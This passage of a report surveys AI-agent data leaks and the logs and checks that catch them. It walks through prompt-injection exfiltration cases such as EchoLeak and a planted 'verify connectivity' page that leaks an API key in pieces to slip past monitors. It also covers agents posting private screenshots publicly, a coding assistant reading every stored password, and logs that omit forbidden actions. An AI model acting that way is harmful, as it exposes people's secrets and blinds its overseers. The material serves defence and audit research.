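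The practice also spread between agents at one software vendor. Agents there started publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that they reused on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. The summaries were reworded leaks, which a search for phrases from the company's internal documents could miss.

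The traces of these runs would have made the disclosures obvious, because they would include commands to create a public repository and upload the images. But the companies' security teams weren't looking at those traces. In the manufacturer's case, the agent ran on an employee's laptop, and in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Glow therefore advises companies to list everyone who has contributed to their private code, including people who have left, and check what each has published. Software that scans for leaked text doesn't help much because it can't read screenshots.

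Glow began notifying organisations on September 9, but believes that others are affected too. It also recommends replacing any password legible in the images, because people may have kept copies even if the images are deleted. Kavichselvan (2026), in *AI Agents Exposed 13,000 Private Developer Screenshots From Hundreds of Companies*, reports that Glow advises blocking certain actions or holding them for approval, including creating a public repository, making a private one public and uploading to a personal account. Such rules on tool calls would suit this case well, because the action itself reveals the problem and nobody has to judge the image's content.

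Agents can also expose data by saving them in files that are later published. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in Claude Code settings files in public repositories. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about an action, it saves the approval in one of these files on the developer's machine, and secrets such as passwords can end up there too. If the developer later publishes the project with the file in it, anyone can read them.

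In these cases the agent may disclose nothing during its run. The run ends with a secret on the developer's own disk, where it may already have been, and the secret is published later. An auditor who examined only the agent's outgoing messages would find nothing wrong. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in places that included the projects' version history, shared settings files and transcripts of conversations with agents. Because a transcript records what an agent did, keeping one for an audit creates another copy of whatever the agent read.

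In a third case, an agent read far more than it needed. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables, stored settings that often include passwords, and exposed live passwords. The assistant admitted to leaking passwords for production systems and access tokens for HR systems after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

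If another company runs the model, an agent can disclose data just by reading too much, because that company receives whatever the agent reads. A trace would show this as a read with an unusually large result. The assistant's admission is a good reason to check the trace, which would show which passwords were exposed and to whom.

### Routes out

Data left by several routes in these incidents, and the software that finally transmits it is often not the agent. The route and the transmitting software determine where an investigator would have to look. None of the demonstrated attacks on Copilot or Grok depended on sending a message, so the table includes the copied leak from Alex's inbox as an example of that route for comparison.

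| Route | Example | What transmits the data | Where evidence would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image that loads by itself | EchoLeak, ReLeak | The user's browser | The agent's answer, browser and network logs |
| Link in a saved file | ReLeak | Software that processes the file later | The file, the tool call that saved it |
| Web request by a tool | ReLeak, Grok | The agent's tool or code sandbox | The trace, the sandbox's network log |
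| Public post | PixelLeak | The agent's tool call | The trace, the public site |
| Published settings or transcripts | Claude Code | Whoever publishes the project | The published files and their history |
| Message | Alex's agent replies to Marco | The agent's tool call | The trace, the mailbox |

Willison calls EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the agent puts private data in a link and the data leave when the user clicks it. Images can leak data in the same way without a click.

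Several of these routes pass through a service that the company or its software already trusts. EchoLeak used Teams, the first ReLeak attack used Bing, and the screenshots in PixelLeak went to GitHub, where the affected companies' developers were already working. A log that records only the first destination would show a familiar name in all three cases. Lists of approved destinations offer limited protection for the same reason. To recognise the disclosure, an investigator would need to know the full address the browser requested from Teams, or which GitHub account received the images and whether it was public.

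Nearly all of these incidents are copied leaks, in which the data leave unchanged, perhaps inside a web address or a picture. That probably reflects how researchers find leaks more than how agents leak. Researchers who demonstrate an attack choose data they will recognise when it arrives, and those who search public repositories look for obviously internal material. Neither method would find the moved hiring meeting from Alex's inbox.

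### Evidence of criminal use

None of these reports identifies a criminal who stole data through an agent. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Cato says it knows of no exploitation of ReLeak, but its statement is weaker than Microsoft's because Cato found the flaws from outside and can't search the records of Microsoft's customers. SearchLeak and the attacks on Grok and Claude for Chrome were also demonstrations by researchers. The disclosures in PixelLeak and the Claude Code files were real, but Glow and Apiiro counted data that anyone could have taken, and we can't tell from those counts whether anyone took it.

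The firms that found these flaws sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But criminals did have time to use the same methods. About five months passed between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak and the announcement of the fix, and the Grok attack still worked about two months after xAI learned of it.

It is unclear how many victims would have noticed. EchoLeak required no action from the victim beyond normal use of Copilot, left the malicious email out of the cited sources and sent the data through a Microsoft service. PixelLeak suggests that companies can miss much more obvious disclosures. The agents made no attempt to hide their actions, and the images were on a public website, yet the manufacturer's security team didn't know about the billing records until Glow contacted them.

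## Logs and what they leave out

Only a complete trace can show that an agent disclosed nothing. In an incomplete trace, the lack of an entry could mean either that no disclosure happened or that one happened and wasn't recorded.

A complete record has an entry for every read and every send. Each entry lists the action and its arguments, the result, the person the agent acted for, the time, and where the data came from. The agent must not be able to alter the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add the user's original instruction, the permissions in force at that moment, and the outcome of any policy check.

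*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example of why the last of these matters. A log shows that an agent sent an email, but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt and that a person approved a second attempt with different wording. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

For the copied leak from Alex's inbox, the relevant entries might look like this:

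| Field | Reading Priya's message | Replying to Marco | Delivery to Marco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the entry | The application | The application | The mail server |
| Time | 09:14:02 | 09:14:31 | 09:14:32 |
| Identity | Agent, for Alex | Agent, for Alex | Alex's account, agent's client ID |
| Action | Read message | Send message | Deliver message |
| Arguments | Message 2207 | To Marco: "Sales came to $41.8 million" | To Marco |
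| Result | Full text, including "$41.8 million" | "Message sent" | Accepted |
| Origin | Priya | Alex's request, Marco's message 2211 | The agent's mail program |
| Hash of the text sent | None | 7c1e…09 | 7c1e…09 |

A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The matching hashes show that the mail server delivered the same text that the application logged. With these entries, an auditor can show that the agent read the figure and sent it to Marco 29 seconds later. The auditor also needs the list of permitted readers as it stood that day, since the entries don't show whether Marco was on it.

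The same fields would record the reworded leak's text, but someone would still have to recognise the sales figures in it. For the delayed leak, the record would also need entries for saving the note and for loading it a week later. The moved meeting would appear as a calendar change shortly after the agent read Priya's message, but nothing would show that the message led to the change.

### What the final answer omits

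Many privacy checks look only at the agent's final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how much these checks miss by running the 1,000 scenarios of their AgentLeak benchmark on five models. The scenarios came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and produced 4,979 usable traces. Each trace covered two runs of the same task, one with a single agent and one with two agents, one coordinating the other.

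Final outputs leaked in 27.2% of two-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of single-agent runs. But messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and their shared memory leaked in 46.7%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that disclosed nothing it shouldn't have, but its message to a second agent had contained the patient's complete medical record.

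In 2,076 runs (41.7% of the total), the final output contained no leak but the agents' messages or memory did. An audit of final outputs would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked somewhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

The gap between leaks in final outputs and leaks in messages between agents varied by model and field of work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of messages between agents, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% and 96.2%. In 62.4% of healthcare runs, the final output was clean but there was an internal leak, compared with 24.6% of corporate runs. Attacks made little difference to messages between agents, which leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks.

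These rates are a poor guide to how often current agents disclose data to outsiders, because AgentLeak also counts needless sharing within an organisation and all five models date from 2024. The results are better evidence of where to look for leaks. In a smaller test, a filter on final outputs removed 98% of the leaks in those outputs but none of the leaks in messages and memory. When El Yagoubi and colleagues extended such a filter to messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

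Final answers can also hide a successful attack. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically fetches any web page its user mentions. The user always asked for a summary of a page, and instructions planted in that page told the agent to "verify connectivity" by requesting a web address that contained the user's API key, a password that programs use. The researchers varied where the instructions appeared, whether the link led straight to the page, and whether the agent should send the key whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

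Lan and colleagues ran the attacker's server themselves, so they could count what arrived without relying on the agent's account. The agent sent data to it in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those 423 runs, the final answer looked harmless, so a check on the output would have missed the attack. In 120 further runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server.

A trace of these runs would have shown the web request and the key inside it. The key is harder to spot when the agent sends it in four-character pieces, each of which could pass for routine technical data. A log that keeps only suspicious-looking requests could omit every piece. Data left in 60% to 90% of runs when the agent split the key, depending on the combination, compared with at least 96.7% when it sent the key whole.

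The experiment favoured the attacker because it used one small model with 7 billion parameters, placed the key in plain view and gave the model no safety instructions. Today's leading models would follow the instructions on such a page far less often. The 95% figure may hold up better than the 88.1%, because an agent that sends data through a tool can still write an ordinary summary afterwards.

### Where to record

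A company can record an agent's activity in the model's transcript, at the tool layer where the application runs the calls, in the operating system, or on the network. Each log records something the others miss.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's transcript | The request, everything the model read, the calls it asked for, its answer | What the tools then did, what a browser did with the answer |
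| Tool layer | Each call as the application ran it, with arguments and results | What a program started by a tool does, tools that run on the provider's servers |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The request behind an action, anything on another machine |
| Network | The destination, time and size of each transfer | The content, if encrypted, and anything that stays inside one service |

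*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between monitoring in the application and monitoring in the operating system. An application monitor may record a successful call to "execute script", while an operating-system monitor records a program writing to a file. Neither can show that an agent asked to tidy some code has installed a back door. A single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can also start other programs that the application never logs.

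AgentSight records both the agent's exchanges with the model and its actions on the system, from outside the agent. It attaches small monitoring programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a connection. It also reads the agent's exchanges with the model just before encryption and just after decryption. It then matches the model's responses to actions by checking whether the agent started the program responsible, directly or through other programs, whether the action followed the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both.

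In one test, an agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent sent an outside server a system file listing the computer's user accounts, and the transfer was disguised as a step in the build. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events and condensed them to 37, and a second model identified the attack. Monitoring slowed three ordinary programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

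A delay breaks this matching. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to schedule a program to run every hour. The agent finishes, and an hour later the operating system's scheduler starts the program, which connects to the attacker's computer. The application's log records the scheduling but not the connection. AgentSight can't link the connection to the scheduling, because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and the delay is far longer than half a second.

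AgentLoupe gives each chain of exchanges with the model an identifier and attaches it to every file the agent writes as a result. Any program that later opens the file inherits the identifier. In one test, a session wrote a malicious instruction into a file that coding agents load when they start, and a separate session later carried it out. AgentLoupe traced the command back to the session that had written the file.

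This would help with the delayed leak only if Alex's agent keeps its notes in files on a computer that the company controls, rather than on a provider's servers. The record would then link the session that answered Marco to the one that read Priya's message, but it wouldn't show that the sales figure passed between them. Bao and colleagues tested only these two cases and have not measured how often the tool misses a link or creates a false one. The tool slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8.0%.

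### Who writes the log

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit a log stored there. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine, the hash of entry *n* is

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

where rₙ is the content of the entry and SHA-256 is a standard way of computing a hash. If someone changes entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

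Someone with full control of the log could still alter an entry and recompute every hash from that entry onwards. To make this detectable, the operator has to periodically deposit the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that if the operator runs the log, an auditor still has to trust the operator, even when the log only accepts additions.

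Hash chains also cannot detect events that were never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third, forbidden email and omits it from the log. The two logs are identical and pass every hash and signature check, so the auditor cannot tell from them which history took place and has to call the question undecidable.

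An auditor can prove a violation from one email if the record of permissions is complete and contains no permission for that email. To support the claim that every email was permitted, the auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any email missing from the log.

That evidence can come from a second record that the agent doesn't control. For Alex's agent, an auditor could compare the agent's log with the mail server's delivery list. A log entry without a matching delivery suggests a false entry, and a delivery without a log entry suggests an omission. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server delivered four.

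Even then, the auditor can't yet attribute the fourth email to the agent, because a person might have sent it from the same account. This could easily happen with Alex's agent, which sends mail from his own mailbox. The sample record avoids the problem because the mail server logs which program sent each message. The server records only mail, so an auditor would also need second records for the calendar, the memory store and the web.

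Few agents seem to have a second writer for their records by default. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, the software running the agent was the only writer of its record. For the same study, models from three vendors and a panel of people read the records of 14 tasks. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' deliberate alterations to the records. According to Zhao, a hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications in the *Hearsay* tests, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

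*Auditable Agents* proposes to measure completeness as the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record. This fraction can't be calculated from the agent's own log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions are missing. Comparing the log with a second record can at least give a lower bound on the number of missing actions.

### The Copilot gap of 2025

Microsoft alone writes Copilot's audit log for most customers, and in 2025 that log turned out to be incomplete. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by Zack Korman of the security training firm Pistachio, describes the flaw. Normally, the log named any file that a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise. But if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file in its summary, the log recorded the interaction without naming the file.

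An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have read company documents through Copilot without leaving a record of which ones. The ordinary file-access log wouldn't have shown them either, because Microsoft deliberately records such reads only as Copilot interactions. The record could also be missing by accident. Korman noticed the gap on July 4, 2025, while testing a feature for his own company's product.

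Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracker still listed the report as "reproducing". Microsoft later scheduled the full fix for August 17 and allowed him to publish on August 18.

Microsoft and Korman disagreed about whether to tell customers about the flaw. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that customers had nothing to install. When Korman pointed to its published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which put it below the threshold for a CVE number. Korman accepts that this follows the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On August 14 Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers. He argues that companies needed to know, especially those that rely on the log to meet legal requirements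 for medical records.

The gap was also older than Korman's report. heise online's *AI assistant* notes that Michael Bargury, a founder of the security firm Zenity, described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Companies may therefore have had incomplete logs for a year or more, and fixing Copilot doesn't restore the missing file names.

Microsoft's fix for Copilot audit records seems to work. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports a test that asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to or citing it. The audit record listed the files Copilot had used. The test used only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out other ways of producing an incomplete entry.

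According to Microsoft's documentation, each record now identifies the user, the time, the agent and the model. For each file, email or other item that Copilot used, the record includes the name, identifier, address and sensitivity label. It also shows whether Copilot read, created or modified the item, whether a policy restricted access, and whether Microsoft detected planted instructions in it. That detection presumably misses the same kinds of attack as the filter that missed EchoLeak and ReLeak.

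The audit record contains an identifier for each message, but not the text of the request or the answer. Office 365 for IT Pros found the full answer in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox. An auditor investigating a copied leak through Copilot would need both the audit record, to show that Copilot had read Priya's message, and the compliance record, to see whether the answer contained her figure. Companies that use other firms' AI applications have to pay Microsoft extra for comparable audit records, which Microsoft keeps for 180 days.

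### Logs as a store of secrets

The sample record contains Priya's sales figure twice, once in the message the agent read and once in the reply. If Marco's job gave him access to the agent's logs, he could read the figure there without the agent telling him anything. The list of permitted readers for her message should therefore also apply to the log.

Logs can contain more sensitive data than the agent sends. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked 100 scenarios per model and found that agents put unnecessary sensitive data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of them. The data appeared in logs even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 74% in tool arguments and 85% in logs. The log rate was higher because the logs also included reasoning about data that the model then did not send.

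An agent may also read its own log and repeat what it finds. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, studied OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on its user's computer, and two related systems. They found that such agents' log files lack redaction, access control and protection against alteration. In one group of tests, an innocent request led the agent to open its log, which contained passwords from earlier work. On a scale where 1 means that no password leaked, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, both on a version of OpenClaw with extra security.

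Detailed logs also create legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if Copilot's interaction records show it opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant, even if Copilot used it only briefly.

Storing less would help, but an auditor who can't see the text of a message can't tell whether it contained a secret. As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content of each entry and erases it after a set period, but keeps the rest of the entry. The hash chain covers a hash of the content rather than the encrypted copy, so the chain still passes its checks after the content is erased.

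For Alex's agent, the remaining entry would prove that it sent Marco a message at 09:14:31. If Marco still had the message, an auditor could compute its hash to confirm that the text was unchanged, but if nobody had a copy, the content would be lost. The company therefore has to keep the content long enough to discover a leak, which means at least a week in the delayed case and possibly more than a year in the Copilot case.

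### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

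Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duty will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that answers ordinary office mail, like Alex's, probably isn't a high-risk system, but one that screens job applicants could be.

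Compliance with Article 12 won't necessarily give an auditor a complete record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the article doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao notes that the article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An international standard and a European one could fill in some of the detail, but both were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

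The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, would require tamper-evident audit records for agents. Zhao found that the draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that Alex's agent sent a message, without recording that it went to Marco.

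## Checking the content and destination of what is sent

The application receives every tool call before running it, so it can check the call and stop a disclosure that a log would only record. A content check searches the outgoing data for protected information. A destination check compares the recipient with an approved list, regardless of the data being sent. An auditor can also run either check later on logged messages.

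### Patterns and fingerprints

Companies already check the content of their employees' mail, a practice called data loss prevention. The simplest check is a pattern rule, which matches the format of the data. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026), Microsoft 365 has more than 300 ready-made patterns for data such as passport numbers and bank accounts, and customers can add their own. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies similar rules to an agent's tool calls. The rules block any argument that contains text in the format of a known type of access key. To prevent bulk copying, they also block any text longer than 10,000 characters.

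Sales figures have no distinctive format. A company could write a rule to detect "$41.8 million", but it would need a separate rule for each other way of writing the number.

A fingerprint identifies a known document. Microsoft's version hashes the word pattern of a standard form, such as a blank patent application, and stores the hash. The customer can require an exact match or set the share of text that must match, between 30% and 90%. Adding a footer can be enough to prevent an exact match. Setting a lower share catches more altered copies but raises more false alarms. Fingerprints don't work on files that contain only images, such as the PixelLeak screenshots.

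Applying these products to agents can leave gaps. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that rules written for users and groups silently exclude agents. An agent outside the rules doesn't appear in the activity reports either, so an auditor could mistake missing coverage for good behaviour. For agents on Microsoft's Agent 365 platform, the rules can block emails, Teams messages and shared files between agents and people. Microsoft doesn't list agents' tool calls among the interactions the rules can block, although its audit log covers them. An agent gets no notice when the rules block something, so its owner has to watch for alerts.

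### Canaries

A canary is a unique marker placed in data so that its appearance elsewhere shows that the data moved. One kind is the honeytoken, a decoy such as a fake password. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use is a reliable sign of a violation. The decoy has to look real, though. *PHANTOM* (2026), which tailors decoys to a particular organisation, estimates that scanners would flag 13% of its decoys as fakes, compared with 39.1% of those made from templates.

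The application searches the model's output for canaries as the model generates it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) searches overlapping stretches of output to catch canaries that would otherwise be split between two stretches.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of catching a theft. If the agent can see *m* real passwords and *k* decoys, and the attacker takes one at random, then

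Pr(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy that leaves. With one real password, four decoys and a β of 1%, the chance is 79%. It falls towards zero if the attacker can tell which password is real. The formula also fits passwords better than facts, because someone who wants the quarter's sales has no reason to take a decoy.

### Models as readers

A model can check whether outgoing text discloses something protected, even in different words. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a model judge with an exact search for personal data in other models' answers. For one Claude model, the judge found leaks in 9.6 percentage points more of the answers, because that model had reformatted the data. For several Qwen models, the exact search found leaks in 4 to 7 points more. These models had printed the data in their visible reasoning before refusing the request,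 and the judge did not count the leaks because of the refusals.

Chauhan and Revankar tested several detectors on attempts to make a small model reveal passwords. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an exact search scored 0.73, a comparison of meaning scored 0.90, and LlamaGuard, a general safety model, scored 0.85. LlamaGuard also falsely flagged 18% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of the other two.

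Using a model to check what an agent sends is also slow. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that simulated customer-service conversations were 74% longer when a model reviewed each action that changed data. The fixed rules in *NOMOS*, their system for turning written policies into such rules, took about three microseconds per decision.

A content check can remove part of a message and let the rest through. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found that 81% to 88% of tool calls by three older models included private data that the tool didn't need. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced this share only to between 36% and 76%. Their program removes, generalises, replaces or shortens such data before the call runs. On 307 calls, it cut their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the arguments remained valid. A similar program could delete the sales figure from the reply to Marco and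 still send the answer about Thursday's meeting.

### Approved destinations

A closed destination list blocks traffic to any destination that nobody has approved. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes how to set one up for agents in a company's cloud. The network refuses all connections except those to a few named hosts, typically including the one that runs the model. Sandboxes for running code usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic triggers a request for approval and goes through a proxy, an intermediary that inspects it. For email, the equivalent is a list of approved addresses or domains.

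A check on the destination doesn't have to recognise the data, so rewording or encrypting them doesn't defeat it. For the same reason, it can't prevent an agent from sending too much to the right person. In an example from *AgentRaft* (2026), a user asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent sends the whole record, including the card number and security code.

### The checks on Alex's inbox

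Suppose Alex's company sets up every check for Priya's message. It writes a pattern rule for "41.8", fingerprints the message and hides a canary in it. It also gives a model reader the message and the list of people allowed to see it. Its destination list allows all company addresses, including Marco's.

| Check | Copied leak | Reworded leak | Inferred leak | Delayed leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
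| Fingerprint | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Canary | Missed, unless the agent copies the marker too | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the note includes the marker |
| Model reader | Caught | Probably caught | Missed | Caught, if the reader still has Priya's message |
| Destination list | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The fingerprint misses even the copied leak because a reply containing one figure shares too little text with the original message. If the pattern rule also covers notes to memory, it detects the delayed leak a week before Marco writes again. The moved meeting passes every check because the calendar entry contains only a new date.

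The destination list would work well if the agent were sending the sales figures to a stranger, but Marco is a colleague. Taking him off the list would stop the agent from sending him the figures, but it would also stop the agent from telling him about Thursday's meeting.

### Rahman and Kim's comparison

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim compared content and destination checks in *The Framing Gap* (2026). They gave an agent a made-up secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted host, then asked it to summarise a web page. The tools only recorded their arguments, so nothing left the computer. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading a page with planted instructions but not after reading a clean page. GPT-4o ignored ten openly worded kinds of attack, but some versions that presented the same leak as part of the task worked every time.

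Rahman and Kim's content guard blocked any request to another host if it contained the secret. It stopped every leak in plain text, but the attacker could have the agent encode the secret first. In a test that was mostly encoded attacks, the guard reduced GPT-4o's leakage only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved guard reversed the encodings they had anticipated and brought leakage to 0%. When they then tried three encodings it wasn't built for, the agent leaked in 33.3% of trials, as often as with no guard, and all of those leaks used the same encoding.

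The closed destination list gave 0% leakage, whatever the encoding. Rahman and Kim point out that this follows from the definitions and isn't an experimental finding. They counted a leak when a request took the secret to any host but the trusted one, and the list blocks all such requests. The list would also block legitimate requests to other hosts, an effect they didn't measure.

Splitting the agent in two also gave 0%. One component read the page but never had the secret. The other held the secret and chose the tool calls but never saw the page, so planted text couldn't reach that component. The split agent kept 90% utility, meaning nine of its ten summaries of clean pages named the main subjects. Summarising suits this design because the choice of tool calls doesn't depend on what the page contains. Alex's agent has to read Marco's message to decide what to send him, so a strict split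 would probably reduce its utility more.

The test used old models (GPT-4o, its smaller version and four small open models). Similar attacks failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, so these leak rates don't describe deployed assistants. The test was also easier for a content check than real work would be. The secret was a made-up string with no legitimate use in the task, so any outgoing copy was a leak, and an innocent message was very unlikely to contain it. By contrast, Alex's agent may properly send the sales figure to the finance team, and "41.8" could appear in an unrelated report.

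### Data split over several requests

A check that examines one message at a time can miss data sent in pieces. In the web-page experiment by Lan and colleagues, when the agent split the data, the share of runs in which the first outgoing request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%, a relative drop of 73%. Some of that drop came from attacks that failed outright. The 73% is only a rough guide, because the same measure taken over the first three requests was 15.8%, when by definition it should be at least as high as for the first request alone.

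Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs each. They tested them only on data sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Destination list | 100% | 0% |
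| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The result of zero leaks is most convincing for the destination list, because the agent tried to send data in every run and the list blocked it each time. But this was an easy test, since the attacker's address was plainly not on the list. The filter for random-looking text had nothing to block. It's unclear why the agent made fewer attempts under the last two filters, which act only after it has written a request.

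A system can look for data sent in small pieces by adding up what leaves over a whole conversation. Chauhan and Revankar built a monitor that estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret and acts when the total approaches a limit. It detected 90% of 50 invented conversations with slow leaks, compared with 12% for LlamaGuard and none for an exact search. It missed conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the system saves it.

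### New recipients

Rahman and Kim's list had only one entry, but agents must often write to people who are not on any list. Yu and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark and a Gemma model to measure the drawbacks of a strict rule. Their rules mostly limited the agent to recipients, channels and web addresses that the user had named, though in banking tasks it could also pay anyone in the account's history.

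| Environment | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, rules | Attack success, no rules | Attack success, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Office | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0.0% |

The small losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but in Slack the agent became almost useless. Slack tasks often involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading, such as a link to an article a colleague posted. The rule can't distinguish these from a destination that an attacker planted. Alex's request would fail too, because he asked the agent to reply to his unanswered messages but didn't name the recipients.

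*Environment Steering* (2026) offers a less strict rule. An agent may invite a new person to an event if their address appears in a meeting request the agent has read, unless an attacker planted it there. The rule therefore still depends on recognising planted text.

Another option is for the agent to ask the user before sending. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user, Evan, told his agent to email Carla, who then asked the agent to email a moving company. One agent checked with Evan before doing so in all three runs shown for it. In another test, Evan didn't want a woman named Noor on any email to a tile studio, but an agent copied her on its reply to the studio. A destination check therefore has to cover everyone who receives a message, including people already on the thread.

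### Approved recipients and services

An approved service can pass data on to an attacker, as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

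OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks the exact web address against an index of public pages that was compiled without access to users' conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data, so the agent can load it automatically. Safe Url asks the user about any other address or blocks it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes this as a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak.

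An approved recipient can also be the wrong person to receive particular data. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with a Llama model, planted text got the agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The rules allowed this because they checked only where the address came from. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested a planted instruction to send an extra message to the task's own recipient. A plain allowlist let the message through, but a permission that also checked the content and allowed only one message blocked it.

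Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the purpose, the destination and each field of data together before a tool runs. It could let Alex's agent send Marco the meeting date but not the sales figure. To apply the rule to the reworded reply, the monitor would need a way to trace "about an eighth short" to Priya's message, because neither the words nor Marco's address would show where the phrase came from.

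## Taint tracking and information-flow control

Taint tracking can connect "about an eighth short" to Priya's message without comparing the two texts. The system labels the message when the agent reads it and copies the label to everything derived from the message, however much the wording changes. Information-flow control adds a policy that allows or blocks each action based on the labels.

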